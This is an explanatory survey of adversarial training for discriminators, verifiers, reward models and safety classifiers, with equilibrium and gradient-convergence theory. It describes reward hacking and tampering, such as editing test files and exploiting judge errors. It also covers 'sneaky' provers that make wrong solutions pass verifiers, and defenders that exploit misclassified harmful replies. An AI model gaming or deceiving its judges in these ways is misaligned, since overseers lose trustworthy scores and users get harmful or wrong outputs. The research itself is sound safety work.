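# Adversarial training of discriminators, critics and reward models for AI safety: theory and failure modes

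## Discriminators, critics, reward models and the games they are trained in

Developers of language models often use a second model to judge what the first one writes. The first model, which is being trained, is called the policy, and it maps each prompt to a probability distribution over responses. The second is called the judge, meaning any model that scores or labels a policy's outputs. Adversarial training means training a model on inputs that an opponent has chosen because the model gets them wrong, usually over several rounds. Developers who train a judge this way hope that each round removes some of its errors, until no opponent can find a bad response that scores well.

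A judge can serve as a training reward or as a filter on a policy's outputs. In reinforcement learning, the policy produces several responses to a prompt, the judge scores each one, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. As a filter, the judge blocks, ranks or passes finished outputs without changing the weights. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) lists both uses for reward models, along with selecting training data. A filter's opponents are users who try one phrasing after another, while a training reward's opponent is the optimiser, because every training step is a small search for a higher score.

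### Kinds of judge

A discriminator distinguishes the policy's outputs from reference outputs, such as human-written ones. It classifies outputs only by their source, so a high-quality output still fails if the discriminator can tell that it came from the policy.

To train a reward model, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The model learns to give the preferred response a higher score, and it can then score new responses that no one has compared.

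A verifier predicts whether a proposed solution is correct without seeing a reference answer. Ordinary programs that check answers are often called verifiers too. For mathematics, *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) mentions comparison with a known answer, formal solvers, and verifiers that are themselves language models. Training on rewards from a checking program is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

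A safety classifier labels a prompt or a response as harmful or harmless, much as a spam filter sorts mail. A critic points out faults in an output, in words or as a test to run; a proofreader's note in the margin is the everyday case. (Reinforcement learning also uses "critic" for the value function, an estimate of future reward, which is a different thing.)

### From comparisons to a trained policy

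Most reward models rest on a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns two scores into a probability that people prefer one response to the other, and training makes the observed preferences as probable as possible. The loss to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_\ell)\sim D}\big[\log \sigma\big(R_\theta(x,y_w) - R_\theta(x,y_\ell)\big)\big].$$

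Here $D$ is the dataset of human comparisons, $x$ is a prompt, and $y_w$ and $y_\ell$ are the responses that the annotator preferred and rejected. $R_\theta(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model with weights $\theta$ assigns to response $y$. The function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the dataset. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the model assigns the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88, and the loss on that pair is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the probability is 0.12 and the loss is 2.13.

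The loss depends only on differences between scores, so a reward model's scale has no natural zero, and adding 10 points to every response's score leaves the loss unchanged. The formula also makes an assumption about people's preferences that may not hold. Yu and colleagues describe alternatives that researchers have proposed for this reason, such as models that give some steps of a trajectory more weight than others.

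The policy then trains to raise the score while staying near a starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R_\theta(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big].$$

$P$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$ is the policy's distribution over responses to $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the policy before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models have the same distribution and grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that the reference model rarely gives. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence, and adding the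 penalty is called KL regularisation.

What does the penalty buy? Suppose developers could set every response probability independently, an idealisation that theorists call the tabular setting and that no neural network allows. The best policy would then be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R_\theta(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

With $\beta = 1$, a response that the judge overrates by 3 points becomes about twenty times as likely, relative to other responses, as it would be under a correct score. A larger $\beta$ shrinks that factor, but it also shrinks the effect of correctly awarded points, because the penalty does not depend on whether the score is correct.

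### Why a fixed judge invites reward hacking

This objective represents what the developers want only through the judge's score. Reward hacking means raising that score without doing better at what the developers meant it to measure. The running example in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) is a cleaning robot. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and one rewarded for using bleach, on the theory that keeping offices clean takes a lot of it, can pour the bleach down the drain. The paper connects the bleach case to Goodhart's law, the economists' rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

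*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites plainer cases from language models: generative judges that accept strings of non-word symbols, test suites that pass programs written only for the visible tests, and answer checkers that reward a right answer reached by invalid reasoning.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. It calls a proxy reward unhackable if increasing its expected value can never decrease the expected true reward. A judge can rank every pair of answers correctly and still fail this condition. Suppose three possible answers have true values 2, 1 and 0, and a judge scores them 2, 1.9 and 0. A policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst 40% of the time averages 1.2 on both scales. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 1.9 by the judge's scores but only 1 in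 true value, so training can raise the score while lowering the true value. The paper proves that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it orders all policies exactly as the true reward does or if one of the two reward functions is constant. The theorem concerns what is possible across all policies and does not predict that a given training run will go wrong.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) turns the definition into a test for a particular run. Reward hacking has occurred between two points in training if the verifier's acceptance rate rose and the rate of correct answers fell. By this test, a policy can produce some hacks throughout training without reward hacking, provided correctness keeps rising. The test requires the true reward, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly lacked it for individual outputs and inferred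 hacking from held-out tests, probes or anecdote.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), gives the usual explanation for why a judge that works well at first fails later. Early in training, the policy writes text similar to the judge's training data, and score and quality rise together. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards responses that were rare in that data, where surface features dominate the score. A fixed judge never receives labels for those responses, so its errors on them persist throughout training.

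Retraining the judge may not remove its blind spots. Wang and colleagues warn in the survey that a judge and a policy that adapt to each other may instead settle on shared ones. This is part of a hypothesis that organises known cases, so it is a risk to check for, not an established law. Retraining also addresses only some failures. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) separates reward gaming, in which the policy exploits mistakes in the scores, from reward tampering, in which it bypasses or alters the scoring process, for example by editing the test file. A better reward model can in principle solve gaming, but the paper describes whether it can do so in practice as "arguably one of the biggest open questions" about the approach.

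### Origins

Training a judge against an opponent goes back to generative adversarial networks. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator $G$, which turns random noise into samples, against a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that a sample is real. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) replaced the generator with a policy for simulated control tasks. Their discriminator learned to distinguish the policy's behaviour from an expert's, and its output served as the policy's training signal, so nobody had to write a reward function by hand. The same year, Amodei and colleagues applied the idea to AI safety. They observed that the learner is a potentially powerful agent, while its reward function is usually "a static object" that cannot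 respond to attempts at gaming it. They suggested making the reward function an agent too, one that looks for situations to which the learner assigns high reward and a human assigns low reward, and they noted the similarity to generative adversarial networks. They did not build this system, and they cautioned that the checking agent would have to be more powerful, "in a somewhat subtle sense", than the agent it checks.

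### Games and equilibria

A game, in the mathematical sense, has players, a set of strategies for each, and payoffs that depend on everyone's choice. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. In matching pennies, the standard example, two people each show a coin. One wins both coins if the faces match, and the other wins both if they differ. In a general-sum game, the payoffs need not cancel. For example, if two drivers must each pick a side of the road, both gain by picking the same side.

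The original adversarial network is zero-sum in its basic form:

$$\min_G \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))],$$

where $x$ is a real sample and $z$ is the noise fed to the generator. As *A game-theoretic approach for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) explains, the game stops being zero-sum once the generator has a cost function of its own. Goodfellow and colleagues already recommended such a change. Early in training the discriminator rejects fakes with such confidence that the shared objective gives the generator almost no gradient, so they suggested having the generator maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

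A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. In matching pennies, the equilibrium is for each player to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. When two drivers approach each other, both keeping left is one equilibrium and both keeping right is another. A saddle point is a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, where the shared objective is at a minimum in one player's variables and a maximum in the other's. If one player picks $x$ to minimize $x^2 - y^2$ and the other picks $y$ to maximize it, the saddle point is $x = y = 0$.

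In a Stackelberg equilibrium, a leader commits first and a follower gives its best response. Consider an examiner who marks leniently or strictly and a student who works or bluffs. The student does better by bluffing under lenient marking and by working under strict marking. The examiner's payoffs are:

| | Student works | Student bluffs |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient marking | 4 | 2 |
| Strict marking | 3 | 1 |

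If both choose at once, the examiner gets one point more by being lenient, whatever the student does, so the student bluffs and the examiner gets 2. If the examiner must announce a rule first, strict marking makes the student work and the examiner gets 3. The order of moves also matters for judges, since a developer who freezes a judge before training a policy makes the judge the leader.

How much of this theory applies to training depends on convexity. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. For example, $x^2$ is convex, and moving downhill on it always leads to its single lowest point. The function $x^4 - 2x^2 + x/2$ is non-convex, with a deep valley near $x=-1$ and a shallow one near $x=1$, so where a downhill path ends depends on where it starts. For a two-player objective, the standard theorems require convexity in the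 minimising player's variables and concavity (the same property upside down) in the maximising player's. Without these conditions, a saddle point may not exist. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimise $(x-y)^2$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise it, both between 0 and 1. This game has no saddle point because the result depends on who moves first. If the minimising player does, its best choice is ½ and the result is ¼, but if it moves second, it can match $y$ and make the result 0.

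Ho and Ermon's proof depends on convexity, which holds for the distributions over states and actions used in the proof but generally not for the neural network weights that their algorithm adjusts. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) makes the same point about generative adversarial networks, where convergence results that depend on convexity do not apply when training updates a network's parameters.

The usual training method is gradient descent-ascent, in which one player steps down the gradient of a shared objective while the other steps up it. Theorems about such methods often concern the average of the strategies over training, but developers deploy the last iterate, which is the strategies held at the end. The two can differ greatly. For example, a player of matching pennies who alternates strictly between heads and tails averages to the equilibrium strategy, which is to play each with probability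 one half, but never uses that strategy in any round.

Much of the difficulty comes from having two learners at once. Training a policy against a fixed judge is an ordinary optimisation problem, because the judge, as the policy's opponent, is part of the environment. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph on the links between game theory and reinforcement learning, Garrido-Merchán (2026) stresses that this holds for a frozen opponent but fails when the opponent is also learning.

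### Four designs

Research on adversarial judges uses four main arrangements. They differ in which models train against each other and in where the ground-truth labels of response quality come from.

In attack-and-retrain designs, an attacker searches for responses that the judge overrates. Developers add those responses to the judge's training data with corrected labels, retrain the judge and repeat the attack. Amodei and colleagues proposed that humans supply the labels. Bukharin and colleagues consider that too expensive and use a second reward model instead. Their attacker is a language model rewarded for responses that the judge scores high and the second model scores low. They add each successful attack to the training data as the rejected response in a preference pair, with an ordinary response as the preferred one. Because the labels are inferred from disagreement between the two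 models, the method cannot catch a response that both overrate.

Prover-verifier games train a verifier on solutions from two kinds of prover. A helpful prover is rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a deceptive prover for wrong ones that it accepts. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes the aim as an equilibrium in which a weaker verifier can reliably check the prover's reasoning. The ground truth in these games is a set of known answers. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) used grade-school mathematics, and its conclusion expresses the hope that later work will need few or no labels. Bukharin and colleagues object that the method cannot be used for general reward modelling because it depends on answers that can be checked by rules.

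A co-trained discriminator learns alongside the policy, as in the original adversarial networks, and its output is part of the policy's reward. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) combines the discriminator with a verifier. A response that fails the verifier gets zero reward, and one that passes gets the discriminator's estimate that a human wrote it. The discriminator's labels require no annotation and contain no errors, since developers know which texts came from people and which from the policy. But the labels record only the source of a text, and the verifier is needed to check correctness because human-written code can be wrong and correct code can look unlike anything a person would write. The policy and discriminator have different objectives, so their game is general-sum.

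The last arrangement keeps the judge fixed and trains the policy against a critic or an attacker. An attacker might write prompts meant to draw harmful replies from the policy, with a frozen safety classifier deciding who won each exchange. A critic might write tests for the policy's program to pass, with a reference solution deciding whether the tests are fair. Amodei and colleagues hinted at such setups when they mentioned systems whose parts train on different objectives and check one another. The fixed judge's decisions serve as the ground truth, and training the players does not correct the judge's mistakes. Both players can benefit from those mistakes. The attacker benefits when the classifier marks a harmless reply as harmful, and the policy benefits when the classifier misses a harmful one.

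## Equilibrium theorems: what an ideal game would guarantee

Game theory gives exact results for idealised versions of three of these designs: the co-trained discriminator, the prover-verifier game, and the attacker who faces a fixed safety classifier. The results describe the players' strategies at an equilibrium but do not show whether gradient training reaches one. They still matter because better optimisation cannot fix a game whose equilibrium is bad.

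### The optimal discriminator

Fix a prompt. Let $p_{\text{human}}(y)$ be the probability that a human writer gives response $y$, and $p_{\text{model}}(y)$ the probability that the policy gives it. The discriminator's output $D(y)$ estimates the probability that a human wrote $y$. It sees equally many responses of each kind and maximises the objective of the original adversarial networks, which for one prompt is

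$$V(D) = \sum_y \Big[\,p_{\text{human}}(y)\log D(y) + p_{\text{model}}(y)\log\big(1-D(y)\big)\Big].$$

In the tabular setting, the discriminator can choose $D(y)$ separately for each response, so it can maximise the sum one term at a time. The slope of a term is $p_{\text{human}}(y)/D(y) - p_{\text{model}}(y)/(1-D(y))$, which is zero at

$$D^*(y) = \frac{p_{\text{human}}(y)}{p_{\text{human}}(y)+p_{\text{model}}(y)}.$$

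Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula in 2014. It applies Bayes' rule with even prior odds on who wrote the response. Substituting $D^*$ back into the objective gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their equal mixture. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero only when the distributions are equal, so a policy that minimises the objective against an optimal discriminator moves towards the human distribution.

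In the design that combines a discriminator with a verifier, Damani and colleagues use $D$ itself as the reward instead of its logarithm. Leaving the verifier aside for a moment, the policy's mean reward against the optimal discriminator is

$$\sum_y p_{\text{model}}(y)\,D^*(y) = \frac12 - \frac14\sum_y \frac{\big(p_{\text{human}}(y)-p_{\text{model}}(y)\big)^2}{p_{\text{human}}(y)+p_{\text{model}}(y)}.$$

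The sum on the right is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence up to a constant factor. It is never negative, so the mean reward cannot exceed ½.

Suppose humans answer a question with A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, while the policy gives each answer half the time. Then $D^*(A) = 0.8/1.3 = 0.615$ and $D^*(B) = 0.2/0.7 = 0.286$, and the policy's mean reward is 0.45. If the policy shifts to 80/20, both scores become 0.5 and the mean reward rises to its maximum of 0.5.

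This result requires the discriminator to re-optimise after every change in the policy. If the scores stay fixed at 0.615 and 0.286, the policy maximises its mean reward by answering A every time, which earns 0.615, rather than by matching the humans. The score for A falls only once the discriminator re-optimises. It is then 0.8/1.8, or 0.444, slightly below the policy's initial mean reward.

Damani and colleagues give their discriminator only selected features of a response. In their bug-fixing task, for example, its input includes the repaired program but not the reasoning that the policy wrote beforehand. The theorem then applies only to those features, and the discriminator gives the policy no incentive to match human behaviour in anything they leave out.

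The verifier also changes the objective. A failed response gets zero reward, so the expected reward is the pass rate multiplied by the mean discriminator score among passing responses. A policy that passes 90% of the time with a mean score of 0.4 has an expected reward of 0.36, while one that matches humans perfectly, and so scores 0.5, but passes only half the time has an expected reward of 0.25. An optimal policy may therefore imitate humans less closely where imitation conflicts with correctness.

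The product is also why Damani and colleagues require a positive score. If the reward were $\log D$, a passing response indistinguishable from human work would earn $\log ½ = -0.69$, less than the zero for a failure, so the policy would maximize its reward by failing every test.

### A discriminator with nothing left to detect

When the two distributions match, $D^*$ is ½ for every response. The policy then imitates humans perfectly, but the discriminator cannot tell good responses from bad ones. If it were frozen at this point and used as a filter, it would give A and B the same score. If it were used as a reward for training a new policy, a policy that always answers B would earn 0.5, the same as one that copies the human 80/20 split. If B is dangerous advice, the equilibrium policy gives it 20% of the time, because humans do, and the discriminator does not penalize it.

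The formula for $D^*$ gives 0/0 for responses that neither humans nor the policy ever produce. These responses add nothing to the objective, so an ideal discriminator could give them any score. The equilibrium theorem therefore doesn't constrain the scores of the responses that a new attacker would try. In Damani and colleagues' game, responses that pass the verifier still get a reward of ½ at equilibrium and those that fail get 0, but this difference comes entirely from the verifier.

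Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning offers a partial way out. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring a reward function from an expert's behaviour, and Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine published the adversarial version in 2018. They restricted the form of the discriminator. For whole responses treated as single actions, it becomes

$$D(y) = \frac{e^{f(y)}}{e^{f(y)}+p_{\text{model}}(y)},$$

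where only the inner score $f$ is learned. The policy can compute $p_{\text{model}}(y)$ for any response, so the discriminator does not have to estimate it. Comparing this form with $D^*$ shows that an optimal discriminator must have $f(y) = \log p_{\text{human}}(y)$. In the example, that makes $f(A) = -0.22$ and $f(B) = -1.61$. These values do not change when the policy matches the humans and $D$ flattens to ½. Developers can then discard the discriminator and keep $f$ as a reward for training another policy.

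As a reward, $f$ on its own reflects how often humans give a response, so a popular misconception would score well. It measures quality only if humans choose each response with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, a standard but strong modelling assumption in this field.

For tasks with many steps, Fu, Luo and Levine's guarantee that the recovered reward transfers to a changed environment holds only under further conditions. Actions must have deterministic outcomes, the true reward must depend only on the state, and any two states must be linked by a chain in which each pair of neighbouring states can directly follow the same earlier state. Text written one token at a time fails the last condition if the state is the text so far. Two texts that extend the same text by one token have the same length, so no chain links a ten-token text to an eleven-token one. Treating the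 whole response as a single action avoids this problem, but the recovered reward is then only the logarithm of how often humans give that response. The restricted form also doesn't help with responses that nobody produced during training, where $f$ is as arbitrary as $D$ was.

### Order of play in prover-verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game in which the judge remains useful at equilibrium. The judge is a verifier of limited ability that has to answer a yes-or-no question, with a message from a stronger prover to help or mislead it. The verifier's loss is low when it answers correctly, while the prover's is low when the verifier answers yes, whether or not yes is correct. Suppose the question is whether 8051 has a divisor other than 1 and itself. A verifier that can divide but cannot search for divisors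 can use the message "83", because it can check that 83 × 97 = 8051. If the number were prime, no message would pass the check.

A good verifier is both complete and sound, two terms from the theory of interactive proofs. It is complete if some prover can always make it answer yes when the correct answer is yes. It is sound if no prover can make it answer yes when the correct answer is no. The verifier that divides has both properties. One that accepts any number without dividing is complete but unsound, and one that always answers no is sound but incomplete.

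Whether an equilibrium has these properties depends on the order in which the prover fixes its strategy, the verifier fixes its strategy, and the problem becomes known. Anil and colleagues compared all eight possible orders, including those with simultaneous moves. In four of them, the problem becomes known before the verifier fixes its strategy. The verifier can then pick the constant answer that happens to be right, so the equilibrium need not involve any checking.

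Letting the prover commit first also fails, even when the problem comes last. The proof uses a small example in which a hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The verifier must identify the bit from the prover's message alone, and the prover's loss is $-\log q$, where $q$ is the probability that the verifier assigns to 1. The prover can either send the true bit or always send the uninformative symbol 2.

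- If the prover commits to being informative, the verifier's best response is to believe the message. When the bit is 0, the verifier assigns probability zero to 1, and the prover's loss is infinite.
- If the prover commits to always sending 2, the verifier can do no better than assign probability ½ to each value. The prover's loss is $-\log_2 ½$, or one bit.

A prover that moves first therefore does best by sending nothing useful. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone", after the propaganda tactic of releasing so much rubbish that people give up on finding the truth. The result depends on the shape of the loss. If the prover's payoff were the probability that the verifier answers 1, the informative and uninformative strategies would both give it ½ on average. The informative strategy would then also be an equilibrium, but the prover would have no incentive to choose it.

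The result is the opposite when the verifier commits to a rule before the problem appears. If the rule is complete and sound, the prover's best response is to send a valid proof whenever one exists, and it gains nothing from lying in other cases, so the verifier's loss is zero. If the verifier gives any weight to an incomplete or unsound rule, there is a problem on which even the best prover cannot convince it of a true yes, or one on which a prover can win a false yes, and an optimal prover will do so. The verifier's loss is then above zero, so it would have done better to commit to a complete and sound rule. Anil and colleagues conclude that reaching a verifier-first Stackelberg equilibrium is both necessary and sufficient for a complete and sound protocol.

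If both players choose simultaneously, complete and sound protocols are still Nash equilibria, but so are some useless ones. For example, if the verifier ignores all messages and the prover sends noise, neither gains by changing strategy alone.

A judge frozen before the policy trains moves first, which is the favourable order, but the theorem also requires the judge to anticipate the policy's best response when choosing its strategy. A judge fitted only to responses from an earlier policy does not do this. The theorem also assumes that the verifier's set of possible rules already contains one that is complete and sound. For some questions there may be no such rule, because a limited verifier may have no way to check any proof.

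### Labels that the players cannot change

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* adapts the theorem to language models. Its verifier scores a proposed solution between 0 and 1 for correctness. The helpful and deceptive provers, the second of which the paper calls "sneaky", are one model given two different roles, and the reward for both has two requirements:

- A solution that fits the role always earns more than one that does not, whatever the verifier's scores. For the sneaky prover, a wrong solution scored 0.1 earns more than a correct one scored 0.9.
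- Among solutions that fit the role, a higher score earns more.

Here completeness means the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier gives each of those solutions a 1. Soundness means the verifier gives a 0 to every wrong solution that any prover could produce. Theorem 1 of the paper states that a verifier-first Stackelberg equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for both properties when the provers can be any deterministic mapping from problems to solutions. The proof also assumes that every problem has at least one correct and one incorrect solution and occurs with positive probability.

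The main step of the proof is that the sneaky prover, at equilibrium, must submit the wrong solution that the verifier scores highest, because otherwise it could gain by switching. The proof assumes that the verifier's loss at equilibrium is zero, so that solution scores 0, and every other wrong solution must too. The helpful prover's role requires it to submit a correct solution, and zero loss means that this solution scores 1.

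Zero loss is a strong assumption. It holds if the verifier can be any function, since one such function accepts exactly the correct solutions, but the paper's experiments deliberately use verifiers much smaller than the provers. The theorem also guarantees little about accepting correct solutions, because completeness requires only one accepted solution per problem. A verifier that accepts one standard solution to each problem and rejects all other correct ones satisfies both completeness and soundness, so the equilibrium verifier can be useless for grading solutions from anyone except the prover it trained with.

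Still, this verifier distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones at equilibrium, whereas the discriminator can no longer distinguish the policy's text from human text, because the two learn from different labels. The discriminator's labels record who wrote a text, and the policy can make them unpredictable by writing as humans do. The verifier's labels record whether a solution is correct. The sneaky prover can make a wrong solution look right but can't make it correct, so there is still a real difference for the verifier to learn.

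*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* gives a small example of the difference between the two kinds of label. In the last round of training, a very small discriminator did barely better than chance at telling the helpful prover's solutions from the sneaky prover's, even though each solution could still be graded right or wrong against the answer key.

The guarantee covers only agreement with the answer key. The paper counts a solution as correct if its final answer matches the known one, so a verifier with zero loss must accept a lucky answer reached by invalid reasoning if the helpful prover submits it. If the key has a mistake, the ideal verifier reproduces it. The paper states that its method will probably be less relevant where ground truth is too hard or expensive to collect. This is the case for many of the judgements that developers want from a safety classifier.

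### Attackers and defenders under a fixed judge

Theorems about attackers and defenders give guarantees about the policy's safety rather than the judge's accuracy. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an attacker writes a prompt $a$, a defender writes a reply $d$, and a fixed reward model scores the pair with $r(a,d)$ between −1 and 1. The defender maximises the score and the attacker minimises it, so the game is zero-sum. Liu and colleagues assume that a plain refusal scores exactly 0 because it is safe but low-quality. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender's reply to any prompt scores at least 0, which they take to mean that it is safe.

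The defender could refuse everything and score 0, so its average score at equilibrium is at least 0. The attacker cannot gain by switching to another prompt, so the defender's average on every prompt is at least as high as its overall average. The defender therefore averages at least 0 on every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends.

*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) objects that an average can hide individual failures. Suppose the defender answers a prompt with an excellent reply (scored +1) 60% of the time and a harmful one (scored −1) 40% of the time. The average is 0.2, so the condition holds. This cannot happen on prompts that the attacker sends at equilibrium, because the defender would gain by dropping the harmful reply. But the defender loses nothing by keeping it on prompts that the attacker never sends, and users may send those prompts.

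To close this gap, Wen and colleagues use a stricter concept, the subgame perfect equilibrium. It requires the defender to give a best response to every prompt, including those the attacker would never choose. They assume that every prompt has some fallback reply that scores at least 0. They then prove that, at this equilibrium, every reply the defender might give to any prompt scores at least 0.

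The proof is short. If a best response gave any probability to a reply below the top score, moving that probability to a top-scoring reply would raise the average. So a best response uses only top-scoring replies, and the top score is at least as high as the fallback's. (With infinitely many possible replies, the proof also needs a technical condition to make sure that a top score exists.)

The proof does not use the attacker, so a defender that maximised its score on every possible prompt would satisfy the theorem even if no attacker existed. In practice, nobody can train on every prompt, and an attacker may help by finding the ones where the defender is still weak. The theorem does not show that it will find them all. Wen and colleagues call an exact equilibrium "generally intractable" for large language models.

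Both theorems define safety by the judge's score. Wen and colleagues use scores from Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, so a "safe" reply at their equilibrium is one that Qwen3Guard scores as safe. Suppose that for some prompt a refusal scores 0, a good answer scores 0.5, and a harmful answer in dense technical language scores 0.9 because the judge misclassifies it. The subgame perfect defender gives the harmful answer every time. Subgame perfection, the stricter concept, makes the problem worse here because it requires the defender to exploit the judge's error on every prompt where that error determines the top score. The attacker won't expose the error either, because it looks for prompts where the defender scores low and so avoids one where the defender gets 0.9.

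The assumption of a safe reply is reasonable for most harmful requests, but refusal is a poor fallback when someone describes an overdose and asks what to do. If the judge rightly gives refusal a negative score there, Liu and colleagues' assumption fails, while Wen and colleagues' still holds as long as some other reply, such as advice to call an ambulance, scores at least 0. Both theorems also rely heavily on the assumption, because if refusing is always safe, a defender that refuses everything already satisfies their conclusion. At equilibrium, the defender also gives a better reply wherever the judge scores one above refusal.

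Both groups change the theorem's reward for training. They give the defender $h$ points for a harmless reply and $-h$ for a harmful one. They add $f$ points if it refuses a harmful prompt or answers a benign one, and subtract $f$ if it does the opposite. Refusing a benign prompt now scores $h-f$ instead of 0, and a harmful answer to a benign prompt scores $f-h$. If $f$ is at least as large as $h$, that harmful answer scores 0 or more and counts as safe by the definition in the theorems. The safety guarantee still holds at an exact subgame perfect equilibrium if every prompt has a reply with the maximum score $h+f$, because the judge labels all such replies harmless. But near an equilibrium, a non-negative score no longer shows that a reply is harmless.

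Liu and colleagues also reward the attacker for using the required format and for preserving the intent of the prompt it started from. An attacker might then pass over a prompt on which the defender fails, because it would lose more of those rewards than it would gain from the failure. The argument from switching prompts therefore rules out only failures whose gain to the attacker exceeds that loss. Wen and colleagues' proof does not use the attacker's reward, so their format bonus does not affect it.

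The table sets out what each theorem needs in order to hold exactly.

| Game | Guarantee at equilibrium | Unrestricted strategies | Exact best responses | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-trained discriminator, as in Damani and colleagues but without the verifier | Policy matches human responses; discriminator outputs ½ | Any response distribution and any discriminator | Discriminator re-optimises after every policy change | Source labels, which are correct but do not record quality |
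| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, for whole responses | Inner score equals the logarithm of human frequency | Any response distribution and any inner score | As for the co-trained discriminator | Source labels; human frequency must also reflect quality |
| Verifier-first game of Anil and colleagues | Verifier is complete and sound | The available rules include a complete and sound one | Prover responds optimally to any verifier | The correct answer to every problem |
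| Verifier-first game of *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* | Helpful prover is always correct and accepted; no wrong solution is accepted | Provers can be any deterministic mapping; verifier can reach zero loss | Both prover roles respond optimally to any verifier | The correctness of every solution |
| Zero-sum game of Liu and colleagues | Average score of at least 0 on every prompt | Any prompt and any distribution over replies | Neither player can gain by changing alone | Negative scores for all harmful replies; 0 for refusal |
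| Sequential game of Wen and colleagues | Score of at least 0 for every sampled reply | Any reply to any prompt | Defender responds optimally to every possible prompt | Negative scores for all harmful replies; at least 0 for some fallback |

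## Convergence theory: when gradient training reaches an equilibrium

A good equilibrium is useful only if training reaches it. The theorems above assume that each player can give an exact best response, but training changes both players' weights in small steps, and each step by one player changes the problem the other faces. An example with only two numbers shows what can go wrong.

### Rotation and damping

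Let $x$ be how much more often a policy uses exclamation marks than people do, and let $y$ be the weight that a discriminator gives to exclamation marks as a sign of machine-written text. The policy trains to lower the product $f(x,y)=xy$, and the discriminator trains to raise it. The only saddle point is $x=y=0$, where the policy matches people and the discriminator ignores exclamation marks. Simultaneous gradient descent-ascent with a step of 0.1 computes both updates from the current values:

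$$x_{t+1} = x_t - 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + 0.1\,x_t.$$

Training starts at $(1, 0)$, with a policy that overuses exclamation marks and a discriminator that does not yet penalise them. The discriminator's weight $y$ rises and the policy cuts back. After 16 steps the policy matches human usage almost exactly, but $y$ is then about 1.08, so the policy keeps cutting and ends up using too few. The discriminator's weight then falls and changes sign, and the pair circles the saddle point about once every 63 steps. Each step also multiplies the squared distance from the saddle point by 1.01, so the path is a widening spiral. After 100 steps the distance has grown from 1 to $1.01^{50} \approx 1.64$. Smaller steps slow the growth but do not stop it, and 1,000 steps of 0.01 still end at a distance of 1.05.

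Adding the regulariser $0.25x^2 - 0.25y^2$ penalises each player for large values. The squared distance then shrinks to 0.9125 of its previous value at every step, so the distance is about 0.01 after 100 steps.

Changing the update rule can have a similar effect. *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems* (Grimmer, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared three rules. In alternating descent-ascent, the second player responds to the first player's new value instead of its old one. On $xy$ this keeps the pair on a closed ellipse, at a distance between 0.98 and 1.03 from the origin. The extragradient method takes a trial step, computes the gradients there, and applies them from the original point. It spirals inwards, reaching a distance of 0.61 after 100 steps, though each step needs two gradient computations.

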